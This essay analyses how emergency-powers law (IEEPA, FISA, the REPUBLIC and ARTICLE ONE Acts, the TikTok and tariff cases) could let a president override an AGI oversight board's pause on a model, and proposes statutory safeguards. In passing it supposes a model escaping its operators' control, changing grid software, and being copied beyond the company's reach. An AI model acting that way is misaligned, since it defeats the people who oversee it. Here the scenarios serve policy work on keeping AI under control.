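The REPUBLIC Act targets some of the emergency powers themselves. Senators Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, first introduced it in June 2019 (The Washington Times, 2019), and Paul reintroduced it in May 2024. That version of the U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* was stricter than the ARTICLE ONE Act. Emergencies would have needed renewal every 90 days and could not have lasted more than five years, even with Congress's approval. The president would have needed a vote before using the Insurrection Act, which allows the use of troops inside the country. In September 2024, a Senate committee dropped these provisions and adopted the ARTICLE ONE Act's yearly renewals and IEEPA exception.

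The version the committee approved, which the U.S. Congress printed that December, kept two provisions that bear on AI. One would repeal most of section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. Section 706(c) lets a president who has proclaimed a war, threat of war, public peril or other national emergency close radio stations or place them under a government department. Section 706(d) gives similar powers over wire communication, but only after a proclamation of war or threat of war.

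Lawyers have argued for years about whether "wire communication" in section 706 includes the internet. If it does, a president could take over the network connections through which a company runs its model without the oversight board's involvement. The ARTICLE ONE Act would leave section 706 in force, and a president who proclaimed a threat of war instead of a national emergency could argue that the Act's 30-day limit did not apply. Repealing section 706 outright would remove a power the president might need to disconnect a model that had escaped its operators' control. An AGI statute could let the president disconnect a model but not operate one.

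The other provision concerns presidential emergency action documents, secret draft orders that the executive branch prepares for a president to sign quickly in an extreme crisis. Presidents have kept such drafts since the Eisenhower administration. The REPUBLIC Act would require the president to send each new or revised document to two congressional committees within three days, and all existing ones within 15 days of the law's enactment. The bill's definition also covers unwritten plans that change government operations once the president declares an emergency.

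If the White House had a draft order for releasing a paused model, two committees would then know about it before any blackout. They could ask which statute it relied on, and Congress would have time to amend that statute. But the bill gives the committees no power to block a draft and sets no penalty for withholding one. Presidents would probably also claim a constitutional right to keep advice on military emergencies confidential. An AGI statute could be narrower, requiring the White House to show the board only those drafts that affect the board's orders.

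The committee's version would also give American people and companies the right to notice and to the record behind the decision when the president uses IEEPA against them. They could sue, and a judge would decide the case afresh. The ARTICLE ONE Act does not give anyone a right to sue.

### Committee approval without a floor vote

Both bills came closest to passage on September 18, 2024. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved the ARTICLE ONE Act by unanimous voice vote, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee approved the REPUBLIC Act by 13 to 1. According to the coalition letter, the two committees had adopted identical text on the National Emergencies Act. The letter's 35 signatories, ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity, urged congressional leaders to attach the reform to the annual defense bill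 or a government funding bill.

Open States' page on the *REPUBLIC Act* dates the Senate committee's written report to December 19, three months after the committee voted, and the Congressional Record (2024) lists the House committee's report on the ARTICLE ONE Act under the same date. Neither chamber had voted on its bill when that Congress ended two weeks later.

The voting record shows little open opposition, so the bill more likely stalled because few leaders had a reason to spend floor time on it. To become law, it needs either the signature of a president, who would be giving up power, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Members also want it for different reasons. Cohen objects to old emergencies, while Roy, in his office's *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), points to the COVID-19 pandemic. Thallam told the senators that when he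 was a committee aide, Democrats and Republicans objected to different emergencies but agreed on upholding Congress's constitutional role. That agreement has been enough to get the bill through committee, but not to make it a priority.

Both reforms are before the current Congress. The Congressional Record shows that the House sent H.R. 10132 to three committees. A broader House bill, H.R. 5220, includes the REPUBLIC Act's sections on section 706 and emergency action documents. The bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January. An AGI oversight statute would face the same obstacle, and a president negotiating over whether to sign it would probably target its emergency clauses first.

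### State emergencies and the Cato proposals

Governors have emergency powers too, and many state laws let them suspend regulations or commandeer private property after any "man-made" disaster. In October 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed limits on using those powers over AI. It cited a poll in which 17 percent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI will destroy humanity, and warned that such fears could make the use of emergency powers routine before any emergency happens.

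Under the proposals, a governor could declare an AI emergency only based on objective, verifiable findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. A declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. Each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would also list in advance which powers a governor could use in AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping ones, including the power to commandeer property.

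Several states adopted limits of this kind after the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Cato complains that these reforms came after governors had already used the powers, which made the debate more partisan than necessary.

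Cato mainly worries that governors will restrict AI too readily, whereas an override of the oversight board would probably release a model. But a governor could use the power to commandeer property for either purpose. During a blackout, for example, a governor might seize a data center to run the paused model. Federal law prevails over a conflicting state order, but if the exclusion clause bound only "the President", the governor's lawyers could argue that there was no conflict. The clause should therefore cover state officials as well.

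The independent finding is the most useful of these ideas for a federal statute, and the hardest to assign. The oversight board knows the most about the model, but it would be judging a challenge to its own order. One solution is to have a grid regulator certify the cause and extent of the blackout, and have the board report on what the model might do if switched on.

### Too long for AI, or too short for a crisis

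Supporters present the 30 days as a compromise. Protect Democracy argues in *The ARTICLE ONE Act* (2023) that the bill preserves flexibility when a president needs it most, immediately after a crisis. Thallam adds that real emergencies should be fairly obvious, so Congress should be able to agree on them, and that its approval would give the response more legitimacy.

Two past emergencies suggest that 30 days is enough time for Congress to act when a danger is obvious. On September 14, 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks, both houses authorized the use of military force. In March 2020, Congress passed a relief law of about $2 trillion within two weeks of the COVID-19 declaration.

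An AI emergency could be much less obvious. The evidence might be classified, and experts might still disagree after a month about whether a foreign state or a faulty program had caused the blackout. A chamber controlled by the president's opponents could, through suspicion or delay, let the declaration of a real emergency lapse, and the president would then be barred from redeclaring it for the rest of the term. The president could ask Congress for a new law, but the same members who had just failed to act would have to pass it. This is a serious drawback for powers that a government needs every day of a long crisis, such as pandemic powers.

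For AI, a stronger objection is that 30 days is too long to wait for a vote. Cato answers worries about speed by noting that its reforms would not prevent a governor from responding in the first hours. If an emergency order restarts a paused model, the damage may happen in those hours. Within 30 days, the model could change control software across the grid, someone could copy it to computers that the company does not control, or the president could order the company to publish it. A vote on day 30 could end the order, but it could not reverse any of those results.

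The length of the window therefore matters less than what the president may do during it. If the president could stop a model for 30 days, the company would lose a month's work, and the ARTICLE ONE Act's timetable suits that power well. Shortening the period to 14 days, or even three, would not make releasing a model safe. If Congress wants to allow emergency releases, the statute would have to limit them to steps that engineers can reverse, such as running the model on isolated copies of the grid's software.

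The objection that 30 days is too short is also much weaker when the emergency power is an override of the board. If the override lapsed, the government would keep its ordinary powers to repair the grid, and the decision about the model would return to the board. The board could still lift its pause if the company produced the evidence it had lacked two months earlier.

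## Exclusions written into the sanctions law: TikTok and the tariffs

Both reform bills exempt emergencies that rest solely on IEEPA, the sanctions law. A president who wanted to avoid a vote in Congress would therefore have a reason to use IEEPA against an AGI oversight board, even though the law is poorly suited to a domestic company. But Congress also wrote into IEEPA a short list of subjects that the president cannot use it to regulate. In 2020 TikTok relied on that list and won a court order in nine days. Tariffs are not on the list, and the importers who challenged President Trump's tariffs paid them for most of a year before they won.

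### What the law grants and withholds

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977 to separate peacetime emergencies from wars. Until then, presidents had used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 for both. To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* lets the president investigate, block during an investigation, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit almost any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Those dealings include the "use" of property. Government lawyers who relied on a foreign investor's stake in an AI company would quote "direct and compel" and "use" to justify ordering the company to switch on a paused model.

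IEEPA also protects people from liability in any court for what they do in good faith under its orders. A company that deployed a paused model on the president's instructions would raise this defense if the board tried to fine it.

Under subsection (b), the president's authority "does not include the authority to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" four kinds of activity: personal communications that transfer nothing of value, donations such as food and medicine, trade in information, and ordinary travel. The president can lift the exclusion for donations by determining that they would seriously impair his ability to deal with the emergency. The exclusion for information has no such exception, although it leaves some export controls in place.

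Congress added the information exclusion in 1988, after the government had seized shipments of magazines and books from embargoed countries and restricted how Americans could pay for material from Cuba. Lawyers call it the Berman amendment, after Representative Howard Berman of California. In 1994 Congress widened it to cover compact disks and CD-ROMs, and to apply "regardless of format or medium of transmission." That phrase allowed judges to apply the exclusion to TikTok, although the media listed in the law are older ones such as microfiche and phonograph records. According to the 1994 conference report, Congress had used the words "directly or indirectly" to give the exclusion "a broad scope." The court quoted that report in *Marland v. Trump*, one of the TikTok cases.

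### The attempt to ban TikTok in 2020

In August 2020 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to prohibit transactions with ByteDance, the Beijing company that owned TikTok. He relied on an emergency over foreign communications technology that he had declared the year before. Commerce drew up five prohibitions, which barred other companies from distributing the app in their stores, hosting it, speeding up or carrying its traffic, or building its code into their own software. None applied to users. The app store prohibition was due to start just before midnight on September 27.

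Judge Carl Nichols blocked it that day. The government argued that it was restricting only deals between businesses and left users free to exchange whatever they liked. Nichols (2020), in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, answered that the purpose and effect of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users to zero, so at a minimum they regulated the users' videos and messages indirectly. He also noted that the exclusion protects "commercial" material. That word would have no effect if the president could block any material by restricting the business deals behind it.

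The government warned that this reading would let a foreign power dominate American data services outside IEEPA's reach. Nichols had described the security concerns at length and did not dismiss them. Lawfare pointed out at the time that he held only that IEEPA's plain terms did not reach this kind of company, and was not second-guessing the government's interest.

A month later, in a case that TikTok users brought in Pennsylvania, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions. She looked at their effect, which was to stop more than 100 million Americans from sharing material on the app. The American Society of International Law's note on the rulings, *An "IEEPA-Free Zone" for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?*, quotes her finding that the government had ignored Congress's "deliberate insertion" of the word "indirectly."

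Nichols extended his order to all five in December, but on different reasoning. In his second opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), he held that a regulator indirectly controls something only if it aims to. Unintended effects are incidental burdens, which the exclusion permits. He relied on *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 appeal by a man who imported political posters from Cuba and objected to limits on travel there. The appeals court had upheld the limits because the government's goals, depriving Cuba of hard currency and making a political statement, had nothing to do with posters.

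Nichols identified the government's aims from its own documents. The president's order and the Commerce memorandum both listed two threats, the flow of user data to China and the spread of Chinese propaganda. The memorandum counted text, images, video and audio as data. The exclusion protects those same materials, and the government's lawyers could not later narrow the aims in their briefs.

The choice between these two tests could decide a case about an AGI oversight board. In the blackout example, suppose the president ordered the grid operators to connect to the most capable defensive software in the country, without naming the paused model, and gave restoring power as the aim. Under Nichols's December test, government lawyers would call the breach of the board's pause an incidental burden. The board would have a much better chance under Beetlestone's test, because the order would in practice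 put the paused model into use.

Both judges issued preliminary injunctions, which required the challengers to show only that they would probably win. President Biden withdrew the TikTok orders in June 2021 and the appeals ended without a ruling, so the two tests remain the views of individual trial judges.

### The ban that Congress passed and the executive did not enforce

In April 2024 Congress addressed the same worry by passing the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless ByteDance sold the app. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Companies that broke the ban faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, and only the Attorney General could bring a case. IEEPA's exclusions did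 not affect this law because they limit the president's powers under IEEPA, not Congress. The Supreme Court upheld the act without dissent on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*, rejecting a First Amendment challenge.

On January 20, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the act for 75 days. He did not make the certification the act required for an extension. Four later orders continued the pause until January 2026, when ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture and kept a stake of just under 20 percent.

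In the January order, Trump cited his responsibility for national security and foreign policy. Attorney General Pam Bondi went further in letters to Apple, Google and other companies, which became public that July. She wrote that Trump had determined an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his constitutional duties, and she read the act as not infringing on his core powers over national security and foreign affairs. She told the companies that they had not broken the law and gave up the government's claims against them.

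Presidents have always had some discretion over which violations to prosecute. Bondi went further and claimed that an act of Congress did not apply where the president found that it interfered with his constitutional duties. This is the Constitution route, and it is legally weak on Jackson's scale because Congress had explicitly prohibited the conduct. The Supreme Court had not ruled on the claim, because *TikTok v. Garland* concerned free speech. Hardly anyone could bring the question to court, since the act gave enforcement to the Attorney General alone and the companies had no reason to challenge a promise not to sue them.

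An exclusion clause would not stop a president from doing the same for an AI developer, because the Attorney General could send a letter like Bondi's to a company that deployed a paused model without the president using IEEPA at all. The board would need its own lawyers, the right to sue in its own name, and penalties that the Attorney General cannot waive. The executive would respond as it did in the January order, which described any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the TikTok act as an encroachment on executive power.

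### The tariff case

President Trump's 2025 tariffs began with Canada, Mexico and China and soon covered almost every trading partner. At one point the rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. No president had used IEEPA to impose a tariff before. The administration relied on the words "regulate" and "importation," which are 16 words apart in the law's grant of powers.

Six justices of the Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Court that none of the nine verbs refers to tariffs or duties, although Congress names them when it delegates the power to impose them. The government could not point to any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Roberts added that IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government's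 reading would make part of the law unconstitutional. He also reasoned that each verb authorizes a distinct kind of action, and that the other eight would be "wasted ink" if "regulate" were as broad as the government claimed.

Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts's further argument from the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the executive must point to clear authorization from Congress, not vague wording, when it claims a power of vast economic and political importance. The government wanted an exception for emergency statutes. Roberts refused, quoting Robert Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." He also refused an exception for foreign affairs, but on the narrower ground that the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, as the government had conceded. Justice Elena Kagan, with Justices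 Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He argued that Congress had chosen broad words so that presidents could respond swiftly to emergencies, and that tariffs were a traditional way to regulate imports. President Nixon had imposed them in 1971 under the same phrase in the older wartime law. Kavanaugh thought it made little sense that a president could block every import from China but could not impose even a one-dollar tariff.

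He also argued that the major questions doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs, where Congress deliberately gives presidents wide discretion. His examples were *Dames & Moore*, the Iran claims case, and *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court let the military detain an American citizen under a law that authorized force without mentioning detention. By his count, six justices would not apply the doctrine to a foreign-affairs case, including Kagan's group, which does not recognize it at all. He added that either house of Congress can restrain a president on its own by refusing to approve funding.

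Kavanaugh remarked that the president had merely "checked the wrong statutory box." Within three days of the decision, Trump had proclaimed new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). Section 122 allows a surcharge of up to 15 percent for up to 150 days to deal with serious balance-of-payments deficits. No president had used it for tariffs before either. Trump cited large trade deficits, although the government had told an appeals court in the same litigation that section 122 had no obvious application to them.

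He also kept using IEEPA to suspend duty-free treatment of parcels worth up to $800. An importer had challenged that suspension in 2025, and the trade court had put the case on hold until the Supreme Court ruled on the tariffs. The trade court then had to decide how the ruling applied to parcels, because the Supreme Court had declined to define how far the power to regulate imports extends.

### An express exclusion and a silent statute

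The express exclusion spared Nichols and Beetlestone from judging how dangerous TikTok was, which courts are reluctant to do in an emergency. They had to decide instead whether videos and messages were information and whether the prohibitions regulated them. Even the justices who read IEEPA most broadly accept its exclusions. Kavanaugh noted in his dissent that Congress had exempted certain categories of goods and that the president cannot put tariffs on them under IEEPA.

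The sanctions law does not mention tariffs, and the Supreme Court justices wrote seven separate opinions interpreting that silence. Two trial courts had ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, soon after the lawsuits began, but courts suspended those rulings during the appeals and the government kept collecting. An express exclusion would weaken the government's case for suspending an order that protects the board, though an appeals court could still suspend it. Importers can at least ask for refunds, which the Court did not address, but a company cannot undo what a model did on the grid while an appeal was pending.

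An AGI oversight board that relied on silence would also start from a worse position than the importers did. Their best argument was that IEEPA contains no word for tariffs. The board would have a weaker version of that argument, because the law does contain "direct and compel" and "use." Congress had long used the word "duty" when it delegated tariff power, and it has no such habit with AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had already relied on the 2015 cyber emergency, declared under IEEPA, to direct the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud providers. The government could not claim a presidential power over peacetime tariffs, but it would certainly claim one over defense during an attack on the grid. Gorsuch thinks the major questions doctrine often gives way when the president has constitutional powers of his own, so even the three justices who applied it to tariffs might not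 apply it in such a case.

The board could argue that Congress gave it a specific power to pause models, and that a specific law should prevail over a general one. The importers argued similarly that Congress had dealt with trade deficits in section 122 and so left no room for IEEPA. The majority decided the case without reaching that argument, and Kavanaugh called it insubstantial. The requirement that a foreign national have an interest in the property would help the board more, but a company with foreign shareholders or customers could not count on it.

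### What an exclusion for the board would have to say

The clause protecting the board's decisions should cover every power in IEEPA. Adding those decisions to the list in subsection (b) would leave a gap, because the list limits only the authority to "regulate or prohibit." That wording suited the TikTok case, where the government was imposing prohibitions, but an order to deploy a paused model would direct and compel. The government could quote the Court's reasoning in *Learning Resources* that each verb covers a distinct kind of action, and argue that the exclusion leaves the power to compel untouched.

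The exclusion should also apply to orders whose purpose "or effect" is to defeat a pause. If the test were purpose alone, the outcome would depend on how carefully the White House drafted its reasons, and since 2020 its lawyers have known to leave out the damaging ones.

The clause should not exempt AI systems as a subject. An exemption that broad would create the IEEPA-free zone that the government warned about, and would prevent a president from sanctioning a foreign laboratory or a company that sold it chips. Only the board's pause orders need protection. Wording such as this would be a starting point:

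> Nothing in this chapter authorizes any person to take, direct or compel an action whose purpose or effect is to suspend or evade a pause order of the Board, or to put into use a system that the Board has paused.

The president could still use IEEPA to stop a model, including one the board had approved. The clause has no exception for when the president finds that the pause impairs the response to an emergency. The exclusion for donations has a similar exception, but if this clause had one, a president who wanted to override the board would make that finding in the same order.

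Three other parts of IEEPA could undermine the clause. The president may issue regulations that define the law's terms, so the AGI statute should define "pause order" and "put into use." Treasury once issued a regulation that read the information exclusion narrowly, and Nichols rejected it in 2020. IEEPA also protects people who obey orders issued under it, and that protection should not extend to anyone who deploys a paused model. The third part lets the government show a judge classified evidence without showing the other side, and that provision expressly creates no right to judicial review. TikTok sued under general administrative law, but the board is part of the government, and courts may doubt whether one federal body can sue another, so the AGI statute must give the board the right to sue.

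This clause would limit only IEEPA, so Congress would still need the broader prohibition on overriding the board. After the tariff ruling, the administration found another statute in less than three days. An administration trying to override a pause on a model would most likely turn to the Defense Production Act.

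## The surveillance law that claimed to be exclusive

The broader prohibition on overriding the board would have to make the AGI statute the only lawful way to put a paused model into use. Congress wrote that kind of rule for wiretaps in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA). In 2001 President George W. Bush approved wiretaps outside its procedures, and his lawyers later defended them with two arguments, one based on a three-word phrase elsewhere in the Act and the other on the Constitution. Congress removed the phrase in 2008, but it could not remove the constitutional argument.

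### The 1978 clause

FISA followed Senate investigations that found presidents of both parties had wiretapped Americans without warrants for decades. It required the government to get an order from a special court that sits in secret before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The 1968 wiretap law had stated that nothing in it limited the president's constitutional power to gather such intelligence. FISA repealed that sentence and added an exclusivity clause.

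*Public Law 95-511* (1978) made FISA's procedures and those of the criminal wiretap law "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. The House had preferred "exclusive statutory means," but the final text left out "statutory," which would have let a president claim that the Constitution supplied another means.

Section 109 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to conduct electronic surveillance under color of law "except as authorized by statute." Section 110 let people sue over illegal surveillance.

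The Act also had its own emergency procedures, so a president could act quickly without bypassing it. The Attorney General could start a wiretap immediately and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit that Congress raised to 72 hours in December 2001. After a declaration of war, the president could wiretap without court orders for 15 days. The House had proposed a year, but negotiators settled on 15 days, explaining that this would give Congress time to consider amending the Act for the war.

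They also recognized a statute's limits. In their report, they adopted Jackson's "lowest ebb" test from *Youngstown* and conceded that the exclusivity clause "does not foreclose a different decision by the Supreme Court."

### The program and its legal defense

In October 2001 Bush authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international communications without court orders when it had a reasonable basis to conclude that one party was linked to al Qaeda. *The New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. A month later the Department of Justice white paper *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006) set out the administration's legal case.

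The department's statutory argument began with section 109, which allowed surveillance "authorized by statute" without specifying which one. After the September 11 attacks, Congress had passed a joint resolution letting the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The department argued that the resolution was a statute and that armies have always intercepted enemy communications. In *Hamdi*, a 2004 detention case, the Supreme Court had already let the same resolution satisfy a law that forbids detaining citizens without an act of Congress. The department concluded that the resolution likewise authorized wiretaps and put the president in Jackson's strongest category.

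The department read the exclusivity clause as a description of the surveillance laws that existed in 1978 and a warning to the president, not as a limit on what a later Congress could authorize. It argued that a clause meant to control later laws would need much clearer wording, and cited a provision of the War Powers Resolution of 1973 as an example.

The 15-day rule was a serious problem for this argument because Congress had considered wartime wiretapping and allowed it for only that long. The department replied that the rule covered only formal declarations of war, last made in World War II, and that Congress expected to revisit the subject in any later conflict. But it is hard to believe that Congress would allow 15 days after declaring war and unlimited time after passing a resolution that does not mention wiretaps. Congress also amended FISA twice in the months after the resolution.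 If the resolution had already freed the president from FISA in the fight against al Qaeda, he had little need for the extra 48 hours that Congress added to the emergency period that December. The department called these amendments general or technical corrections.

The Supreme Court weakened the argument further in June 2006, when it held in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* that the same resolution did not override the rules Congress had set for military trials. The case did not concern surveillance, but it showed that the resolution did not automatically displace every older limit on how the president fights a war.

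The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* pointed out that, on the administration's reading, a general resolution on the use of force could override at least some prohibitions that make an exception for conduct authorized by statute. An AGI statute that barred anyone from deploying a paused model "except as authorized by law" would have the same weakness. If Congress authorized force against the foreign state on the night of the blackout, government lawyers would argue that finding and removing that state's software was a normal part of the fight.

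The Department of Justice's constitutional argument did not depend on the resolution. The department maintained that if FISA did forbid the program, the statute was unconstitutional in this conflict, because finding the enemy was part of commanding the armed forces and the president had determined that FISA was too slow for that. It said it could not fully explain the determination in an unclassified document. It cited a 2002 opinion in which the FISA appeals court "took for granted" that the president has inherent authority to gather foreign intelligence, though it admitted that the court had not analyzed the question extensively.

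The constitutional claim also supported the government's reading of the statute. Courts try to avoid reading a law in a way that raises serious constitutional doubts if another reading is "fairly possible." The department therefore argued that its reading of section 109 had to be only fairly possible, not the best one. A drafter should expect government lawyers to make the same argument about any ambiguous phrase in the AGI statute, because an order given during an attack will nearly always raise a constitutional question.

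### Briefings without a vote

The administration briefed congressional leaders of both parties, including the heads of the two intelligence committees, on the program more than a dozen times. The rest of Congress did not know about it, and the members who knew could do little. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying he could neither fully evaluate nor endorse the program because the secrecy rules kept him from consulting staff or lawyers.

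The administration did not ask Congress to amend FISA to allow the program. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales first said that members of Congress had advised him such a bill would be difficult or impossible to pass. He later said that Congress could not have passed one "without compromising the program." Critics took his first explanation as a sign that the administration had expected Congress to refuse.

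If the president had to give only a few leaders classified notice before overriding the AGI oversight board, those leaders would be in Rockefeller's position. The board itself should receive the notice. Its members would need security clearances, staff who could read the same material, and permission to show it to a judge.

### Why the courts never settled the question

Two trial judges ruled against the program, but appeals courts overturned both rulings without deciding whether it was legal.

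The American Civil Liberties Union sued in Detroit with other groups and individuals, and in August 2006 Judge Anna Diggs Taylor ordered the NSA to stop the program. The Sixth Circuit suspended her order that October, and in July 2007 it told her to dismiss the case, *ACLU v. NSA*, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They had to show that the NSA's conduct had injured them, but they could not prove that it had intercepted their communications because the government kept its targets secret. Lederman (2007) noted in *The Sixth Circuit Opinions in the TSP/FISA Case* that two of the three judges found no standing but none agreed with another's analysis. The third, Judge Ronald Gilman, thought that the lawyers among the plaintiffs could sue and that the program violated FISA. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2008.

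The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, an Oregon charity, had better evidence. The Treasury Department had accidentally given its lawyers a classified document that seemed to show surveillance of their calls. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court on national-security grounds, and the appeals court barred the plaintiffs from using the document. Judge Vaughn Walker then held that FISA displaced the privilege, and used public evidence to find the government liable. According to JURIST's *Ninth Circuit dismisses Islamic charity wiretapping suit* (2012), he awarded $40,800 in damages and $2.5 million in legal fees and costs.

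The Ninth Circuit reversed that judgment in *Al Haramain Islamic Found., Inc. v. Obama* (2012) on the ground of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government for damages unless Congress has clearly consented. Section 110 allows a suit against "any person" who breaks the law, but the court did not read this as consent to suits against the government. Congress had expressly consented to such suits under several other parts of FISA, but not this one. The digital-rights group EFF explained that claims under Section 110 could therefore proceed only against individual officials. The court dismissed the claim against the one official still in the case, the FBI director, because the allegations against him were insufficient.

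The criminal penalties did not help either. Only the Justice Department could have prosecuted anyone, and it had approved the program. The phone companies that helped the NSA faced dozens of lawsuits, but in 2008 Congress gave them immunity. Even before that, the wiretap law had protected companies if the Attorney General certified to them in writing that the law did not require a warrant. A similar provision in the AGI statute would let the Attorney General release a paused model by letter. Only a written release from the board should protect a company that deploys a paused model.

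The board should be able to show standing more easily than the Detroit plaintiffs could. It would know which order the president had overridden, and the statute could require the company to tell it within an hour that a paused model was running. The statute would also need to waive the government's immunity explicitly, since *Al-Haramain* shows that a right to sue "any person" may not cover the government.

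### The 2008 repair

Congress rewrote the clause in July 2008, in a law that also gave the government broader surveillance powers. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, repeats that the listed procedures are the exclusive means of conducting electronic surveillance and adds that "only an express statutory authorization for electronic surveillance" can create another. Congress also deleted "authorized by statute" from the criminal section. An official now needs authority under FISA, a listed chapter of the criminal code, or another law that expressly authorizes electronic surveillance.

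These changes defeat the argument that the 2001 resolution authorized the program, because the resolution does not mention surveillance. They also remove the conflict between the exclusivity clause and the criminal section, which had let the department argue that the looser provision should control. An AGI statute should use the same list of exceptions in its prohibition, its penalties and its exclusivity clause.

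Under the 2008 law, a later statute can authorize surveillance outside FISA if it does so expressly, even if it does not name FISA. An express-reference clause would require the later statute to name FISA as well. The difference matters for AI because Congress will pass many laws that mention AI systems for other reasons. If the AGI statute let any "express authorization to deploy an advanced AI system" override the board, a defense bill directing the Pentagon to deploy such systems could qualify, even if nobody in Congress was thinking about paused models. The exception should require a later law to refer to the board's pause orders.

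Congress also left gaps. The wartime provision still applies only after a formal declaration of war, so it does not cover the conflicts Congress usually authorizes. In 2024 Congress raised the maximum prison term to ten years and the minimum damages for an American to $10,000, but it left the words "any person" unchanged in the section on lawsuits.

### One Congress cannot bind the next

A clause like the 2008 one tells courts how to treat laws that Congress has not yet written. It runs into an old rule, which the Supreme Court stated in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), that one legislature cannot limit the powers of its successors. Congress can always repeal a law or make an exception to it, but it is harder to say whether an earlier Congress can dictate the words a later one must use to do so.

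The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto, gives a president 60 days, or 90 in some cases, to end the use of troops in hostilities that Congress has not authorized. Under Section 8(a)(1), nobody may infer authorization from a later law, including a spending law, unless that law specifically authorizes the hostilities and states that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. Congress was reacting to *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), in which an appeals court had treated military spending bills and an extension of the draft as approval of the Vietnam War.

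The test came in 1999, when President Clinton joined NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo. A House vote on authorizing the air campaign tied 213–213. In May, days before the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out, Congress passed an emergency spending law that paid for the operation but did not mention the resolution. According to Lawfare, Congress declined to formally authorize the war but funded it.

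The bombing continued past the deadline. The Department of Justice's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) argued that this was lawful. The department reasoned that section 8(a)(1) would be unconstitutional if it prevented a later Congress from approving a war through a spending law, because the Constitution allows Congress to give approval that way. A later Congress need not use "magical passwords," a phrase from a 1955 Supreme Court case on deportation procedure. The department therefore treated section 8(a)(1) as a "background principle." A spending law's failure to mention the Resolution may count against authorization if the law is wholly ambiguous, but the spending law prevails if Congress's intent is clear.

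The department found clear intent in a law that paid for this particular operation. That is a reasonable inference, but lawmakers can vote to pay for forces already in combat without approving of the war, and section 8(a)(1) was supposed to keep lawyers from treating funding as approval. Thirty-one members of Congress sued, but the courts dismissed their case for lack of standing, so nobody outside the executive branch tested the department's conclusion.

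In a 2000 opinion, the department wrote that the explicit wording of the War Powers Resolution could not bind a later Congress, yet in a 2006 opinion it cited the same wording as an example of what FISA lacked. A drafter can still learn from the two opinions that government lawyers will treat a vague later law as permission unless the statute has an express-reference clause, in which case they have to show that the later law is clear.

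The Supreme Court took a similar view of express-reference requirements in a case about prison sentences. An 1871 law provides that when Congress repeals a criminal statute, the old penalties still apply to earlier crimes unless the new law "shall so expressly provide." In 2010 Congress reduced the mandatory sentences for selling crack cocaine without stating whether the reduction covered people not yet sentenced for earlier crimes. One of them, Corey Hill, had sold 53 grams in 2007. The old law required ten years for that amount, and the new one required five.

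In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied the lower minimum by five votes to four. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that a later Congress may exempt a new law from an older one "either expressly or by implication as it chooses." He found the implication in six considerations, including the unequal sentences the old rule would have produced. The 1871 law still had some effect as a background principle, because judges had to assure themselves that the ordinary signs of meaning pointed clearly toward the exception. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, disagreed about the crack law but agreed that requirements of this sort are "ineffective." So no justice thought the 1871 law could force a later Congress to use particular words.

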